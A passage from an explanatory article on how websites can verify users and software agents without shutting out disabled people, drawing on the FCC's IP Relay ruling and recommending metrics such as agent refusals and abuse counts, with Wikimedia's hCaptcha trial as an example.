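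The FCC's *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Relay Service* (2012) ended that arrangement by requiring providers to take reasonable steps to verify new users before handling their calls, except in emergencies. The service, which the National Association of the Deaf had told the FCC many deaf and hard of hearing people used, stayed open. Shops still couldn't reject relay calls, but the FCC urged them to check that the payment was valid, as they should for any telephone order.

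A relay operator handles calls at human speed, but software can send thousands of requests at once, so a site needs a firmer limit than a shop did. The FCC's approach is still a good model for sites, which can check new users, keep urgent help available and look for signs of fraud in the transaction. Closing the route would hurt honest users most, because abusers could go back to posing as ordinary visitors.

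### What to measure afterwards

Wikimedia's developers had several improvements ready but held them back because they couldn't tell whether a change would help or do harm. A site that changes its checks should measure at least four things:

- **Failure and abandonment by assistive technology users.** Logs alone won't show this unless the site tries to detect disability. It can instead pay disabled testers to sign up regularly with their own equipment, including agents, and compare their results with the general drop-out rate.
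- **Refusals of declared agents.** The site should record the agent, the page and the reason, and include refusals by its CDN.
- **Complaints.** How long each person waited and whether they finished the task are more useful figures than the number of complaints.
- **Abuse.** The site should count the fake accounts or bookings that got through each route, and the staff time spent removing them.

It helps to measure before the change as well. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[SPIKE] Review hCaptcha measurement plan* describes a trial on the English and French Wikipedias in which hCaptcha would first run for a week without challenging anyone. The developers could then compare how many people finished an edit before and after challenges began.
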